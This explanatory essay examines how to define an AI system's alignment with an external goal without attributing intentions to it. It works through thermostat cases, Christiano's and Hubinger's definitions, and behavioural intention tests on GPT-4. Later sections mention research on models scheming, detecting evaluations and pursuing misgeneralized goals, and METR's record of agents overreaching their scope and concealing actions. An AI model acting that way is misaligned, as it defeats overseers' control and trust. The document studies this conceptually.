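# Defining a System's Alignment with an External Goal Without Assuming It Has Intentions

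## What alignment with an external goal is, and where intentions enter

Alignment is a relation between a system and a target. The system may be a device, an organism, a program, a trained model or an institution. The target is a state, pattern, rule or goal outside the system. An aligned system agrees with its target in some respect, and most of the difficulty is in specifying which one. People speak this way about thermostats (does it keep the room at 20°C?), civil services (does it carry out the government's programme?) and, most often today, artificial intelligence. A person or group that supplies the target, by wanting something or by giving instructions, is called the principal.

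In the best-known definition in AI research, from Paul Christiano, an AI system is aligned with someone when it is trying to do what she wants it to do. Trying seems to require an intention, which is a mental state that commits its holder to bringing something about and normally relies on beliefs about how to do it. Hardly anyone thinks a thermostat has intentions, and it is unclear whether a language model does. So it is worth knowing whether alignment can be defined for such systems without assuming that they try to do anything.

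Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who speaks of AI alignment has to say which thing must match and what it must match. They find three quite different pairs of answers in the machine-learning literature. On the view they call Task Reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, so its measurable behaviour on a task has to match the developer's intentions. Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs in actual use create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. Under Takeover Avoidance, a highly capable future system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the world. A recommender that maximizes clicks, as its designers wished, and polarizes its users in the process is aligned under Task Reliability but misaligned under Social Judiciousness. Jha and colleagues think that the ideals can also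 conflict in practice. Making a model more accurate may reassure a researcher who worries about misinformation but alarm one who worries about takeover, since it also makes the model more capable.

Defining alignment with an external goal is in one way easier than the older philosophical task of saying what makes a system goal-directed at all, because the goal is given. A theory of goal-directedness has to identify the system's own goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how anyone could tell a system directed towards one goal from a system directed towards a more finely specified one. For example, a thermostat's goal could be a room at 20°C or only a sensor at 20°C. The same difficulty arises for a definition of alignment if it requires working out the system's own goal and comparing it with the external one, as Takeover Avoidance seems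 to do.

### Three places for an intention

Intentions can enter a definition of alignment through the system, the target or the system's origin. For example, someone might hold that a thermostat tries to keep a room at 20°C. The householder who set the dial wants the room at 20°C, and an engineer designed the device to control temperature. Removing intentions from one of these places does not remove them from the other two.

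*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a common definition of AI alignment as making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with those that its creators or operators intended. Scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so according to the same document, current research in practice deals only with behaviour, or "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." This narrower definition no longer mentions the system's goals, but it still depends on the developers' intentions.

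Targets differ in how much they involve anyone's mental states. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as things an AI system might align with. An instruction is something a person said or wrote, and an intention is a state of her mind. Her interests are what is good for her, which she may not want or even know about. Some targets don't depend on what anyone wants. For example, one can compare a taxi driver's route with the shortest route between two points, which is a fact about the map whether or not anyone wants to take it. Any intentions in this comparison belong to the driver, who is the system being assessed.

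Origin is the easiest of the three to overlook. A pebble in a hollow rock has no designer, but a camper could watch it to find out whether the rock is steady, and then the target comes from her. Definitions that appeal to what a thing is *for* need particular care. *Screwdriver Philosophy*, an essay on the philosopher John Searle's account of technical functions, says that mere physical objects have no functional properties. It says Searle explains functions by separating features that exist independently of conscious observers from features that are relative to observers. If he is right, "for" brings back the intentions of a maker or a user. Many philosophers of biology disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* uses the term teleonaturalism for attempts to state what makes claims about purpose true without mentioning any psychological agent's intentions.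 One such attempt appeals to proper function, the effect for which selection kept a thing's predecessors.

A definition that doesn't assume the system has intentions can still coherently mention what the principal wants. But it then doesn't apply to systems without a principal, such as the kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of a mammal's blood near 90%.

### Real attribution, as-if attribution and none

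People may also talk of a system's goals without meaning that it has intentions. Saying that a system really has an intention is a claim about what goes on inside it, and that claim can be wrong. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes a test from animal psychology in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward and is then conditioned so that it no longer wants the reward. If the rat keeps pressing, the psychologist Dickinson concludes that it was pressing out of habit and not to get the reward.

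As-if attribution is weaker. It describes a system as having goals or beliefs because the description predicts its behavior well, without claiming that the system has them. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses the word "agent" in roughly this way, for anything usefully described as pursuing goals. A driver who sees a person walk up to a crosswalk does better to infer that the person wants to cross than to calculate a path from their leg movements. Such a description is rarely useful for a rock and often useful for a walking robot, though someone recycling the robot can treat it as just metal. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) went somewhat further in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, arguing that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, and sometimes necessary to express what is known about its state.

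We can also explain a thermostat's behavior without attributing goals or intentions to it. When the room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a contact, which lets current flow to the heater. This explanation includes every step of the mechanism.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between real and as-if intentionality. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right, but that clear cases would remain on either side of a blurred line. Okasha's example is the hunting spider *Portia*, which takes long detours around obstacles, losing sight of its prey on the way, as if it had planned the route. Experiments showed that the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. An observer who assumed it had a plan would predict many of its detours correctly but be wrong about how it makes them. As-if attribution also depends on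 the observer, because its usefulness varies with who is predicting what, as Korinek and Balwit accept for their own notion of an agent.

### Policies, utility functions and counterfactuals

Three technical terms recur in definitions of alignment, and none of them presupposes a mind.

A policy is the rule that maps what a system receives to what it does. The thermostat's policy is to switch the heater on if the sensor reads below 20°C and to switch it off otherwise. A policy can also be probabilistic, giving the chance of each action.

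A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. For the goal of a room at 20°C, one could use

$$u(T) = -|T - 20|$$

where *T* is the temperature of the room. A room at 19°C then scores −1, a room at 15°C scores −5, and nothing beats the 0 for exactly 20°C. Economists often use utility functions to represent what an agent wants, but here the function describes the target, and anyone can write it down without supposing that the thermostat prefers anything. Some goals do not fit the format. Korinek and Balwit mention lexicographic preferences, where no amount of a lesser good makes up for any loss of a greater one.

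A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, "If the room had been at 23°C, the thermostat would have switched the heater off" can be true even if the room has never been that warm.

### Four test cases

Four simple devices show where definitions of alignment come apart.

A clock has stopped at ten past four. The target is to show the current time, and twice a day the clock does.

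A ball rolls down the side of a bowl and settles at the bottom. If someone pushes it, it rolls back. Taking the bottom as the target, the ball gets there from many starting points and returns after disturbances, which are the two traditional signs of goal-directed behaviour. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, uses a marble in a bowl to argue that the signs are not enough, since the marble has no goal. He adds that caring about whether the marble returns does not give it one. (Whether the marble could still be *aligned* with a target that somebody else has is less clear.)

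A thermostat is connected to a broken heater. Its sensor and switch work, so it closes the circuit whenever the room is below 20°C, but the room stays cold.

The last device is a thermostat wired backwards. It switches a working heater off when the room is below 20°C and on at 20°C or above. The heater never comes on in a cold room. If the sun warms the room to 21°C, the heater starts and the room gets hotter until the heater can't warm it any further.

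On a winter night, both faulty thermostats leave the room cold and get the same score on the utility function above, while the stopped clock may show the correct time. Judged by results at a single moment, the clock would then rank above the thermostat with the dead heater, though most people would say the thermostat is the one still doing its job.

### Five requirements for a definition

These cases suggest five things that a definition of alignment should do.

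1. It should exclude accidental match. At ten past four the stopped clock shows what a working clock shows, and the difference is counterfactual: if it had been five o'clock, only the working clock would have shown five. Trained programs present a less innocent version of the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe programs that competently pursue a goal their designers did not want, do well in training all the same, and do badly in new situations. Unlike the clock, such a program is good at something, which makes the match in training easier to mistake for alignment.

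2. It should allow an aligned system to fail. The thermostat with the dead heater responds correctly to every reading and the room is still cold. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the corresponding point about harm: an aligned system may cause it by accident or through effects outside the system, and a misaligned system may happen to cause none. Theories of goal-directedness face the same demand. Okasha gives the case of a salmon on its way to a home stream that has dried up, where a theory has to explain how the journey can have a goal that no longer exists.

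3. It should tell working for a target from working against it. A stronger heater would cure the thermostat with the dead heater. Fitted to the thermostat with the reversed wiring, it would make a warm room hotter still. Jha and colleagues draw a similar line between harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence, and it matters for the same reason: more ability reduces the former and may increase the latter.

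4. It should not make everything aligned with whatever it does. For any policy at all, one can write a utility function that gives 1 to every course of events in which the system follows that policy and 0 to every other. Each system is then a perfect maximizer of some function, the stopped clock included. The ball in the bowl raises the same worry without the mathematics. Bedau considers the option of accepting every system that settles into an equilibrium as goal-directed, and cites the philosopher Ernest Nagel's reply that the concept would then apply to nearly all processes and so distinguish nothing.

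5. It should fix the target independently of the behaviour under judgement. If an observer reads the target off what the system does, then the backwards thermostat has the target of a cold room in winter and meets it every night. Bedau notices this about broken systems generally: on a purely behavioural test they come out as directed towards the wrong goal, when they ought to come out as broken. Reading the target off the results is no better. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later did severe harm, a critic with only the outcome to go on could declare the inventor misaligned in retrospect, although it had done what people at the time wanted. He compares negligence law, under which courts judge an act by what someone could have known beforehand.

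The last two requirements are easy to confuse. A definition could meet the fourth by making each system misaligned with most targets, yet still let a judge choose, after the fact, the one target that makes the system look aligned.

Researchers disagree about whether a definition must meet all five. Jha and colleagues define Task Reliability so that a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. By that standard, the thermostat with the dead heater is misaligned, and no aligned system can fail. If an aligned system is one that "does what we want it to do", it can also be aligned by luck, at least on a single occasion. Social Judiciousness covers harm from both incompetent and competent systems, so it doesn't require separating a broken heater from reversed wiring. Großmann acknowledges a broader usage in which harmful outcomes are enough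 to make behaviour misaligned, but he thinks researchers should distinguish this from deviation from a target set in advance.

People disagree about the ball for another reason. Someone who finds it absurd to say that a ball has a goal may still be willing to say that it is aligned with a target at the bottom of the bowl, because it is misaligned with a target anywhere else. On that view, the fourth requirement rules out only the utility-function trick, and the ball is a harmless, very simple case of alignment.

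## Alignment as trying to do what someone wants

If alignment means trying to do what someone wants, a ball in a bowl is not aligned with anyone, however reliably it rolls to the bottom, because it isn't trying to do anything. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, models this definition on a human assistant who tries as hard as he can to do what his employer wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction. He may know too little about the world to notice a bad side effect of his actions, or too little about his employer to realise that she would mind. He may even build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano calls him aligned in all these cases, because he uses the word to describe the assistant's motives, not his knowledge or ability. Teaching the assistant more about his employer would make him better at his job without making him more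 aligned.

Separating motive from ability distinguishes an incompetent employee from a dishonest one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. Christiano grants that a broader definition that also counts errors as misalignment would be defensible. He prefers the narrower one because the broader one includes many problems that he considers much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques.

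The definition also meets the five requirements well. An assistant who secretly works for a rival is not aligned with his employer, even if his errands happen to suit her this week. Alignment doesn't depend on competence either, since an honest assistant who fails is still aligned and a skilled saboteur is not. The employer's wants supply the target, so nobody has to infer it from what the assistant does, and most of the things he might do would not be attempts to give her what she wants. It would be hard to find a simpler definition that meets all five requirements, provided the system has motives.

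Thermostats don't try to do what anyone wants, and Christiano more or less accepts that his definition doesn't cover them. He says alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low levels of capability. If an assistant can't recognise its principal or communicate with her, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. A thermostat can't recognise a householder, so the definition applies to neither the thermostat with the dead heater nor the one with reversed wiring, and it gives no reason to prefer either.

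### Apples and oranges

The phrase "trying to do what its principal wants" is ambiguous when an AI system is wrong about what she wants. In Christiano's example, the system goes to the shop to buy apples because it thinks she likes them, but she prefers oranges.

Philosophers distinguish two readings of a phrase like "trying to do what she wants." On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the phrase refers to what she in fact wants, which is oranges, and the system isn't trying to get her those. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the phrase gives the content of the system's aim, which is to do what she wants, whatever that turns out to be. The system does have that aim, along with a false belief that she wants apples. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so he calls this system aligned.

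A system can also pass the de re test and fail the de dicto one. If it simply wanted everyone to have oranges, nobody would notice the failure until the principal stopped wanting them. Carlsmith thinks that people sometimes overlook this difference between trying to do what someone wants and sharing her values. On his account of the de dicto reading, the system needs something like a hypothesis about what its principal wants, and has to act on it. Christiano adds that an aligned system would also try to follow her preferences about how it learns what she wants. It would decide whether to ask her about the fruit based on how much she seems to care, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. It could misjudge that too and still be aligned.

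This makes it harder to define alignment without assuming intentions. The system with the apples can be both mistaken and aligned only on the de dicto reading, which assumes more psychology than the de re reading does. The system must have an aim of its own and must also represent what another person wants. For example, one might say that a guided missile is trying to hit a ship, but it is much harder to say that it is trying to hit whatever the admiral wants hit.

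### What Christiano leaves open

Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise". He expects it to correspond to some more precise concept, but thinks this may not become clear until researchers have made significant progress on the problem. He is unsure how words such as "intention", "incentive" and "motive" apply to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a trained system's motive is whatever its training optimized for, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and they mostly pursue other things.

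He considers "what H wants", where H is the principal, even more problematic than "trying". He thinks that part of the alignment problem is clarifying what this expression means and how an AI system could use it to guide its behaviour. This seems to conflict with his remark that the problem is getting an AI to try to do the right thing, as opposed to figuring out which thing is right. Perhaps he means that designers must settle what it is for a person to want something, but can let the system find out what H wants at a given time.

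In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same property. He contrasted it with a system that works at cross purposes to humanity, for example because it wants a great many paperclips. The name helps distinguish the property from outcome alignment, where a system actually brings about what its principal wants, but the definition still uses the word "trying".

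### An objective read off behaviour

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger restated intent alignment without the word "trying". In the version that Carlsmith quotes, an agent is intent aligned when the optimal policy for its "behavioral objective" is aligned with humans. The behavioral objective is the goal that the system appears to be optimizing for, judging by what it does. The optimal policy is what the system would do if it pursued that goal and never made a mistake. The system is therefore aligned if people would be happy with the result of that policy. As in Christiano's definition, the system's actual mistakes don't affect whether it counts as aligned.

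The restated definition can be applied to the two thermostats, with the householder in place of humanity. Judging by its switching, the thermostat with the dead heater appears to be optimizing for a room at 20°C, and flawless pursuit of that goal would keep the room warm. The thermostat with reversed wiring appears to be optimizing for a room as far from 20°C as possible, and flawless pursuit of that goal would be worse for the householder than the device she has. Both leave her cold tonight, but the definition distinguishes them without assuming that either has a motive.

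*Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a reply to Hubinger, questions what "intent" still means here. It points out that Hubinger's intent alignment is exactly what must be combined with competence at the behavioural objective to get behaviour that is good for humans. Intent alignment is thus whatever that competence leaves out, and nothing in the definition makes it a state of the system. The post considers replacing the behavioural objective with one inside the system, which would make "intent" more apt but bring back the problem of finding that objective.

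Carlsmith has a different worry about optimal policies, which remind him of a test proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this test, an advanced AI system should stay aligned, or at least fail safely, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. Carlsmith doubts that there is generally a fact about what an arbitrarily capable version of a given agent would do. He sees no single "omnipotent Joe", and still less a single omnipotent version of the Coca-Cola company or his mother's dog.

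The thermostat example supports Carlsmith's point. An ordinary thermostat's goal could be to keep the room at 20°C or only to keep its sensor at 20°C, and its behaviour can't reveal which, because it can only switch a heater on and off. But a system that pursued the sensor goal perfectly might seal the sensor in a warm box and let the room freeze. Whether the thermostat is intent aligned therefore depends on a difference that never shows in its behaviour. Carlsmith prefers to ask how a system would behave after a particular process of improvement, such as a certain kind of retraining.

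His own definitions refer only to abilities that the system actually has. He calls behaviour misaligned if the designers didn't intend it and it arises from problems with the system's objectives. If an AI system tries to make money on the stock market, as its designers intended, but loses money because it misjudges a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. The behaviour of a system that runs an electricity grid is misaligned if its designers want it to supply two towns but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms.

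Carlsmith then calls a system *practically aligned* if it doesn't behave in a misaligned way on any input it will actually receive. It is *fully aligned* if it wouldn't do so on any input compatible with the physical conditions of our universe. He counts only inputs that arrive through the channels the designers intended, since a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery would change his mind. If the storms never come, the grid controller is practically but not fully aligned. Full alignment doesn't require the system to share anyone's values. A cleaning robot doesn't need to know its owner's politics, and a system could be fully aligned by shutting itself down or asking for guidance whenever it receives an input its designers didn't plan for.

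A system can be practically aligned by luck, as a stopped clock can be right at ten past four. Full alignment removes the luck by adding a counterfactual. Both definitions still rely on psychology, because applying them means attributing a piece of behaviour to the system's objectives rather than to a mistake, and Carlsmith says that he has no rigorous account of how to do this. In the stock-market case, *given* the system's false belief about the share, its designers would prefer it to be trying to lose money, so in a sense it is trying to do something that they don't want. Calling it aligned requires a common-sense view of its objectives and abilities together. The designers' intentions don't cover every case either, so there may be no answer to whether they intended a robot to react in a certain way to an asteroid impact. Carlsmith is prepared, if necessary, to stop talking about alignment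 and speak only of unintended or catastrophic behaviour.

### Intention as a counterfactual

One can also keep the word "intention" and define it in other terms. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intended an outcome if he would have acted differently had his action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapt this to AI systems. In their simplest case, Alice waters her plants. She wouldn't want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still burn it down if the car were certain to be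 destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the payout and only foresees the loss of the car.

The exact version needs three ingredients. The first two describe the agent's state of mind: a probability distribution over causal models, which records what he thinks affects what, and a utility function. The other is a reference set of alternative actions. An agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* if, for some alternative *a′* in the reference set,

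$$EU(a) \le EU(a' \text{ with } O \text{ fixed at the value that } a \text{ would give it})$$

and the inequality fails for every smaller part of *O*. *EU* is expected utility by the agent's own lights. Once *O* is taken care of, he has no reason left to prefer *a*.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man with two job offers. Each job pays $1,000, which is worth 5 to him. The first would also impress his girlfriend (worth 3), and the second would please his parents (worth 2). Working either job subtracts 1 from the total. He takes the first job.

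| What he does | What he gets regardless | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First job | nothing | 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 |
| No job | the money | 5 |
| No job | an impressed girlfriend | 3 |
| No job | both | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Second job | the money | 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 |
| Second job | an impressed girlfriend | 5 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 9 |

When the alternative to the first job is no job, guaranteeing him only the money or only his girlfriend's admiration would not keep him at home, since 5 and 3 are both less than 7. Guaranteeing both would keep him at home, so he intends to earn the money and to impress her. When the alternative is the second job, guaranteeing her admiration is enough to make him switch, because 9 exceeds 7. In that case he intends only to impress her and takes the money for granted.

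The man's beliefs, desires and choice are the same in both comparisons, so whether he intends to earn the money depends on which alternative the theorist puts in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model, and suggest using a natural default, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expects.

Ward and colleagues correct an odd result of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose a video recommender gets utility whenever its user keeps watching, and the best case for it is a user who falls asleep with the app running. The earlier definition implies that the recommender intends to bring about only this case, although it can't influence whether the user sleeps. Under the revised definition, the recommender intends the watching it causes, but not the watching that would have happened anyway.

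Both versions still include beliefs and a utility function, and the beliefs matter most when an attempt fails. Suppose the assistant with the apples is certain that his principal wants apples. Her having what she wants is worth 1 to him, and the trip lowers his utility by 0.1. Given his beliefs, buying apples is worth 0.9 and staying at home is worth 0. If she were going to have what she wants regardless, staying at home would be worth 1. So he intends her to have what she wants, which is the verdict Christiano would want. In fact, she wants oranges. If the calculation used this fact instead of his belief, it would find no intention, because buying apples leaves her without what she wants, just as staying at home does, and so achieves no outcome that could have been guaranteed instead. The definition can separate his motive from his ignorance because it uses his beliefs.

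Because it is hard to examine an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural definition. A system "behaviourally intends" an outcome if it adopts a different policy when the observer guarantees that outcome. The definition uses a model of the world as it is, and the observer doesn't need to know the system's beliefs or utility function. They apply the test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program had always found the coin at the far end of the level in training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the far end, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

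Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the system is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximizes expected utility whatever the observer changes, and if it departs from an alternative policy only when this gains it utility. Such a system can't be wrong about how its world works, though it can still be unlucky, so the proof doesn't cover systems that make the assistant's kind of error. The thermostat with the dead heater illustrates a drawback of the test. The room will be cold whatever the thermostat does, so fixing the room at that temperature changes nothing, and the thermostat doesn't count as intending to warm it.

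### Whether language models intend anything

Ward and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to ascribe intentions to GPT-4. In one demonstration, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers add that an ambulance is already on the way, it recommends the aspirin. Its advice changes once help is guaranteed, so by the behavioural test it intended him to seek help. In another demonstration, they instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. It gives hints about yellow fruit, stops when the user says the word, and continues if he says "apple" instead.

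The argument behind these demonstrations is that GPT-4 is close enough to the ideal agent of the proof for its behavioural intention to roughly match intention in the fuller sense, relative to a roughly correct model of the world. GPT-4 adapts fairly robustly to changes in its prompt across tasks as different as programming, translation and general knowledge. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far the argument holds. It is also unclear what counts as a language model changing its policy, so they treat any difference in the meaning of its output as a change.

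This standard is low enough that a thermostat meets it. If the room is guaranteed to be at 20°C tonight, a working thermostat leaves the heater off, so if a changed output is enough to show intent, the thermostat intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues say that ascribing intent becomes more appropriate the better one can model a system as a rational agent, and GPT-4 adapts to far more than a thermostat does. The argument that GPT-4 has intentions therefore has to rest mostly on the breadth of its adaptation, and the individual demonstrations add rather little.

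One of Ward and colleagues' own examples is a problem for their behavioural definition of intention. A user asks GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it does. When the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4, it refuses. Taken at face value, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach him. Or it may have recognized them all along, and the new wording only led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, in which case teaching him may have been intentional. Both explanations fit the observed behaviour, so choosing between them requires knowing what GPT-4 believed, which the behavioural definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

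*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the case against using mental terms for AI systems. It compares research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals, with 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers read too much into anecdotes, and Summerfield and colleagues think people readily do the same with AI systems by adopting what Dennett calls the intentional stance. The paper doesn't claim that scheming is impossible, and it allows that inferring humanlike mental states from humanlike behaviour may be reasonable. But it finds that the experiments often don't support the mental terms used to describe them.

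Some researchers found that language models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use, and concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can be trained to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals and report that it wavers. A model might waver in the same way if it were instructed to recommend one dessert but had information that another was better, and that wouldn't be considered a threat.

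Summerfield and colleagues' most general objection is that a language model has no single identity that could do the pretending, since users can prompt it to take on many characters. To pretend, someone has to keep her own beliefs and desires while acting on different ones. They compare the model to an accomplished actor who can play a gangster convincingly, even when he has to improvise. We learn nothing fundamental about what the actor wants, or what he will do outside that fiction, from the fact that his character would kneecap a rival.

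The banana game then looks like weak evidence of a desire. The researchers gave GPT-4 the goal, so its hints may show only that it can follow instructions and play a part. The heart-attack case looks stronger, because nobody in the conversation told the model to send the user for help. That response came from its training, though one could still say that training gave it a default part to play. The complaints about experimental method concern work on models up to mid-2025, and better experiments could resolve them. The objection about identity concerns what it takes to have a desire at all, and it isn't clear that better experiments would settle it.

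The two sides are partly discussing different things. Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* a system does something, which may last for only one reply. Summerfield and colleagues deny that such replies reveal lasting beliefs and desires. For Christiano's definition, it matters a good deal whether playing someone who tries to help counts as trying to help. If the errands are real, an actor playing a devoted assistant buys the same fruit and asks the same questions about apples and oranges as a devoted assistant would, but the actor would behave differently if given another role.

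## Alignment as correct behaviour or good outcomes

Someone who only cares about the fruit may not mind whether her assistant is devoted or only pretending to be. Two definitions of alignment likewise leave out the system's mind. One is based on what the system does, and the other on the outcomes.

For the behavioural definition, let *X* be a set of inputs. For each input *x*, let *P(x)* be the set of outputs that the target permits. A system with policy *f* is aligned over *X* if

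$$f(x) \in P(x) \text{ for every } x \in X$$

In the thermostat's case, *x* is a temperature reading. *P(x)* contains only "on" for readings below 20°C and only "off" for the rest. The thermostat with the dead heater gives the permitted output for every reading, so it is aligned. The one with reversed wiring always gives the wrong output. If a clock's inputs are times of day, the stopped clock is aligned over the set that contains only ten past four, and over hardly any other set. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses a similar definition, in which a "judge function" assesses each input-output pair. Jha and colleagues' Task Reliability is also close to this definition.

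On the outcome definition, a system is aligned if what happens is what the target requires. Both faulty thermostats fail this test on a winter night. On a mild day, when the room is at 20°C anyway, the one with the dead heater passes, but so does a thermostat that was never installed. Outcome alignment therefore usually also requires the system to *bring about* what its principal wants. Testing this means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system, which requires knowing what the system caused but not whether it has a mind.

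If alignment is defined as correct behaviour, an inspector with a rule and a record of inputs and outputs can check it without deciding whether a language model has beliefs. The argument for defining it as good outcomes is that people ultimately care about outcomes. The householder bought a thermostat to have a warm room, and if the room stayed cold, any good intentions the device had would matter little to her.

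Honest mistakes are harder to classify. If *P(x)* permits only oranges, an assistant who buys apples in good faith is misaligned. The think tank CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* is similarly strict. It counts any divergence from what developers or users intended as misalignment, including when a model misunderstands the context and tells someone to walk to a car wash. A more lenient rule could permit whatever a sensible assistant might buy, given only what he has been told. The honest assistant would then count as aligned, but so would a saboteur who found out for himself that oranges were wanted and bought apples out of spite.

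### Whether anything inside the system matters

On AI safety researchers' online forums, some people hold that alignment depends only on a system's inputs and outputs. They point out that nobody can yet read a system's computations reliably, and that a system affects the world through its outputs. Others find this usage absurd. They would not call a system aligned if it wanted to murder everyone but couldn't get away with it, or if it kept forming vicious plans that a separate routine cancelled. Defenders of the wider usage reply that people call two countries aligned when their interests coincide, and that engineers call machine parts aligned when they are in the right positions.

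The murderous system is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Presumably it would act on its wish if it could get away with it, so some input would lead it to produce an output that isn't permitted. If *X* includes that input, the behavioural definition already counts the system as misaligned. The objectors have instead noticed that the inside of a system can be good evidence of how it would behave on inputs nobody has tried.

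The system that cancels its vicious plans is a harder case, because by assumption it never misbehaves on any input. Anyone who still calls it misaligned must think that what happens inside it matters for its own sake. One contributor suggests that it might matter if an AI system suffers, or simulates people who suffer, while giving harmless answers. The behavioural definition doesn't count this suffering, but the outcome definition can, since suffering inside a computer is also an outcome.

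Outcome alignment has a different problem because it doesn't separate better aims from greater ability. Replacing the dead heater improves the outcome as much as correcting a reversed wire would. Under one proposal from the same forums, research counts as alignment work if it leads to more desirable results at the same level of difficulty, and as capabilities work if it brings harder results within reach. This helps to sort research, but it doesn't determine whether a particular system whose room is cold is misaligned. Some defenders of outcome alignment accept that the concept is rough, but prefer it to a precise concept of something other than what matters.

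### Judging a system after the event

Großmann argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, using his example of the Transformer's inventor, who is misaligned only in retrospect. He attributes the problem to the word "intention", which can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that the user would have endorsed. A critic can therefore describe almost any harm as unintended once it has happened. "Misaligned" then means only that something went wrong, and no test could show that a system is not misaligned.

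Judging alignment by outcomes also makes the verdict depend on when it is made. A year after its invention, the Transformer might have harmed no one. The verdict could change after ten years and change back after fifty, even though the system did nothing further. Großmann therefore wants the target fixed in advance.

That may not be enough if the target mentions consequences. In another of his examples, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds, for use in a treatment. A pathogen that relies on a closely related form of binding then emerges, or turns out to have existed unnoticed, so the same assistance could now help someone do harm. If the target was "do nothing that could help to cause an epidemic", its wording hasn't changed, but whether the system met it depends on facts that nobody knew. An assessor therefore has to fix the relevant state of knowledge as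 well as the target. Fixing the target also has a drawback, because people's values change, and Großmann expects AI systems to help change them.

Großmann's argument doesn't rule out outcome alignment. Someone can fix a target in advance, such as "the room is at 20°C at midnight", and check it with just a thermometer. A defender of the outcome definition can therefore accept his demand and still judge by results. But she can't use those results to tell bad conduct from bad luck, which people investigating an accident generally want to do.

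Investigators can still use outcomes to decide where to look for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI uses AI models to find places in past ChatGPT conversations where the user's mood deteriorates, and then to assess whether misaligned behaviour by ChatGPT might explain the change. The change in mood does not by itself establish that ChatGPT was at fault.

### Misalignment as unauthorised conduct

Organisations that record AI incidents mostly define misalignment by conduct. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) acted clearly against the user's intention. Each case is scored for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions). The scores rise with how much oversight it would have taken to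 catch or stop the agent, so an incident can score highly without harming anyone.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The definition doesn't require harm. OpenAI had earlier not disclosed its agents' activity on a dormant wiki because, it said, the activity wasn't a security incident. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company then promised criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach.

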